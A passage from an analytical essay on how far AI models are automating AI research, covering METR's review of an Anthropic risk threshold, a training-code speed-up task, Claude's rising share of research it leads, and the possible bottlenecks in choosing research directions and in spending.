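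Part of the dispute is about a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no special importance for the improvement function. How much the factor rises when the next model replaces the current one matters more.

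### The training-code task

Anthropic also compares builders of different ability on the same job by giving each new model code that trains an AI and asking it to make the code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up on this task as equivalent to four to eight hours of work by a skilled person.

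These figures are measurements of output, but Anthropic produced them itself and nobody has audited them. A more capable builder clearly did much better, which rules out, for this task and this range of ability, the version of the fixed-target model in which every competent builder reaches the same level in one step.

The scores are weaker evidence about the shape of the improvement function, because their growth looks different in different units. The speed-up grew 17-fold in 11 months. That is a rise from 1.6 to 5.7 doublings of speed, or from 67 to 98 per cent of running time saved. The last measure leaves almost no room for further gains.

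The starting code must also have been very slow. If a model can make it 52 times as fast on the same hardware, the original ran at less than 2 per cent of the best possible speed. A laboratory that spends billions on training has strong reason to use faster code than that, so the speed-up possible in practice is probably far smaller.

Doubling the speed of training would still give the successor twice as much training compute for the same money. If Anthropic's index responds to compute as Epoch's does, rising about 15 points for a tenfold increase, the doubling would add 4.5 points, or about two months of progress at the current rate. But once the code runs nearly as fast as the chip allows, further gains need new methods, and a model's score for making existing code faster may not show whether it can find them.

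The task is thus a good test of one part of building a successor. It leaves out choosing the data, deciding which experiments to run and judging whether a change will still work in a much larger model. Harder coding tasks come a little closer to that work. Claude's success rate on those with the least precise instructions rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Mythos Preview completed two of the three AI research tasks in its system card that would take more than 40 hours.

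### Who leads the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from these data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast depends on the method of extrapolation. A straight line from 1 per cent through 26 per cent reaches 51 per cent in February 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work instead rise by the same factor as before, the share reaches 92 per cent by then.

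Neither extrapolation predicts how good the successors will be. If Claude takes over a quarter of the projects from people who would have done them just as well and as quickly, its share rises by 25 percentage points, but the next model is no better than it would have been. A growing share suggests stronger feedback only if Claude does the work better, faster or more cheaply than the people it replaces, or frees them for more useful work.

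Researchers told METR in interviews that AI speeds up development mainly as an assistant. METR concludes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some of the researchers saw "signs of life". The experiment with unpublished NeurIPS papers supports this conclusion, since the original authors rejected what the agents produced.

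Choosing what to investigate could therefore become a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes, even though METR saw no sign of one in algorithms, compute or data. Making agents faster would then help less and less until they could also make good choices about what to investigate.

Money could also become a limit. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. Five more doublings would bring it to $240,000 a day. The real cost to OpenAI may be only a tenth of the list price, but dprkay thinks that even then spending could double only a few more times. When spending on agents levels off, it will be easier to see how much of the faster progress came from using more agents and how much from using better ones.
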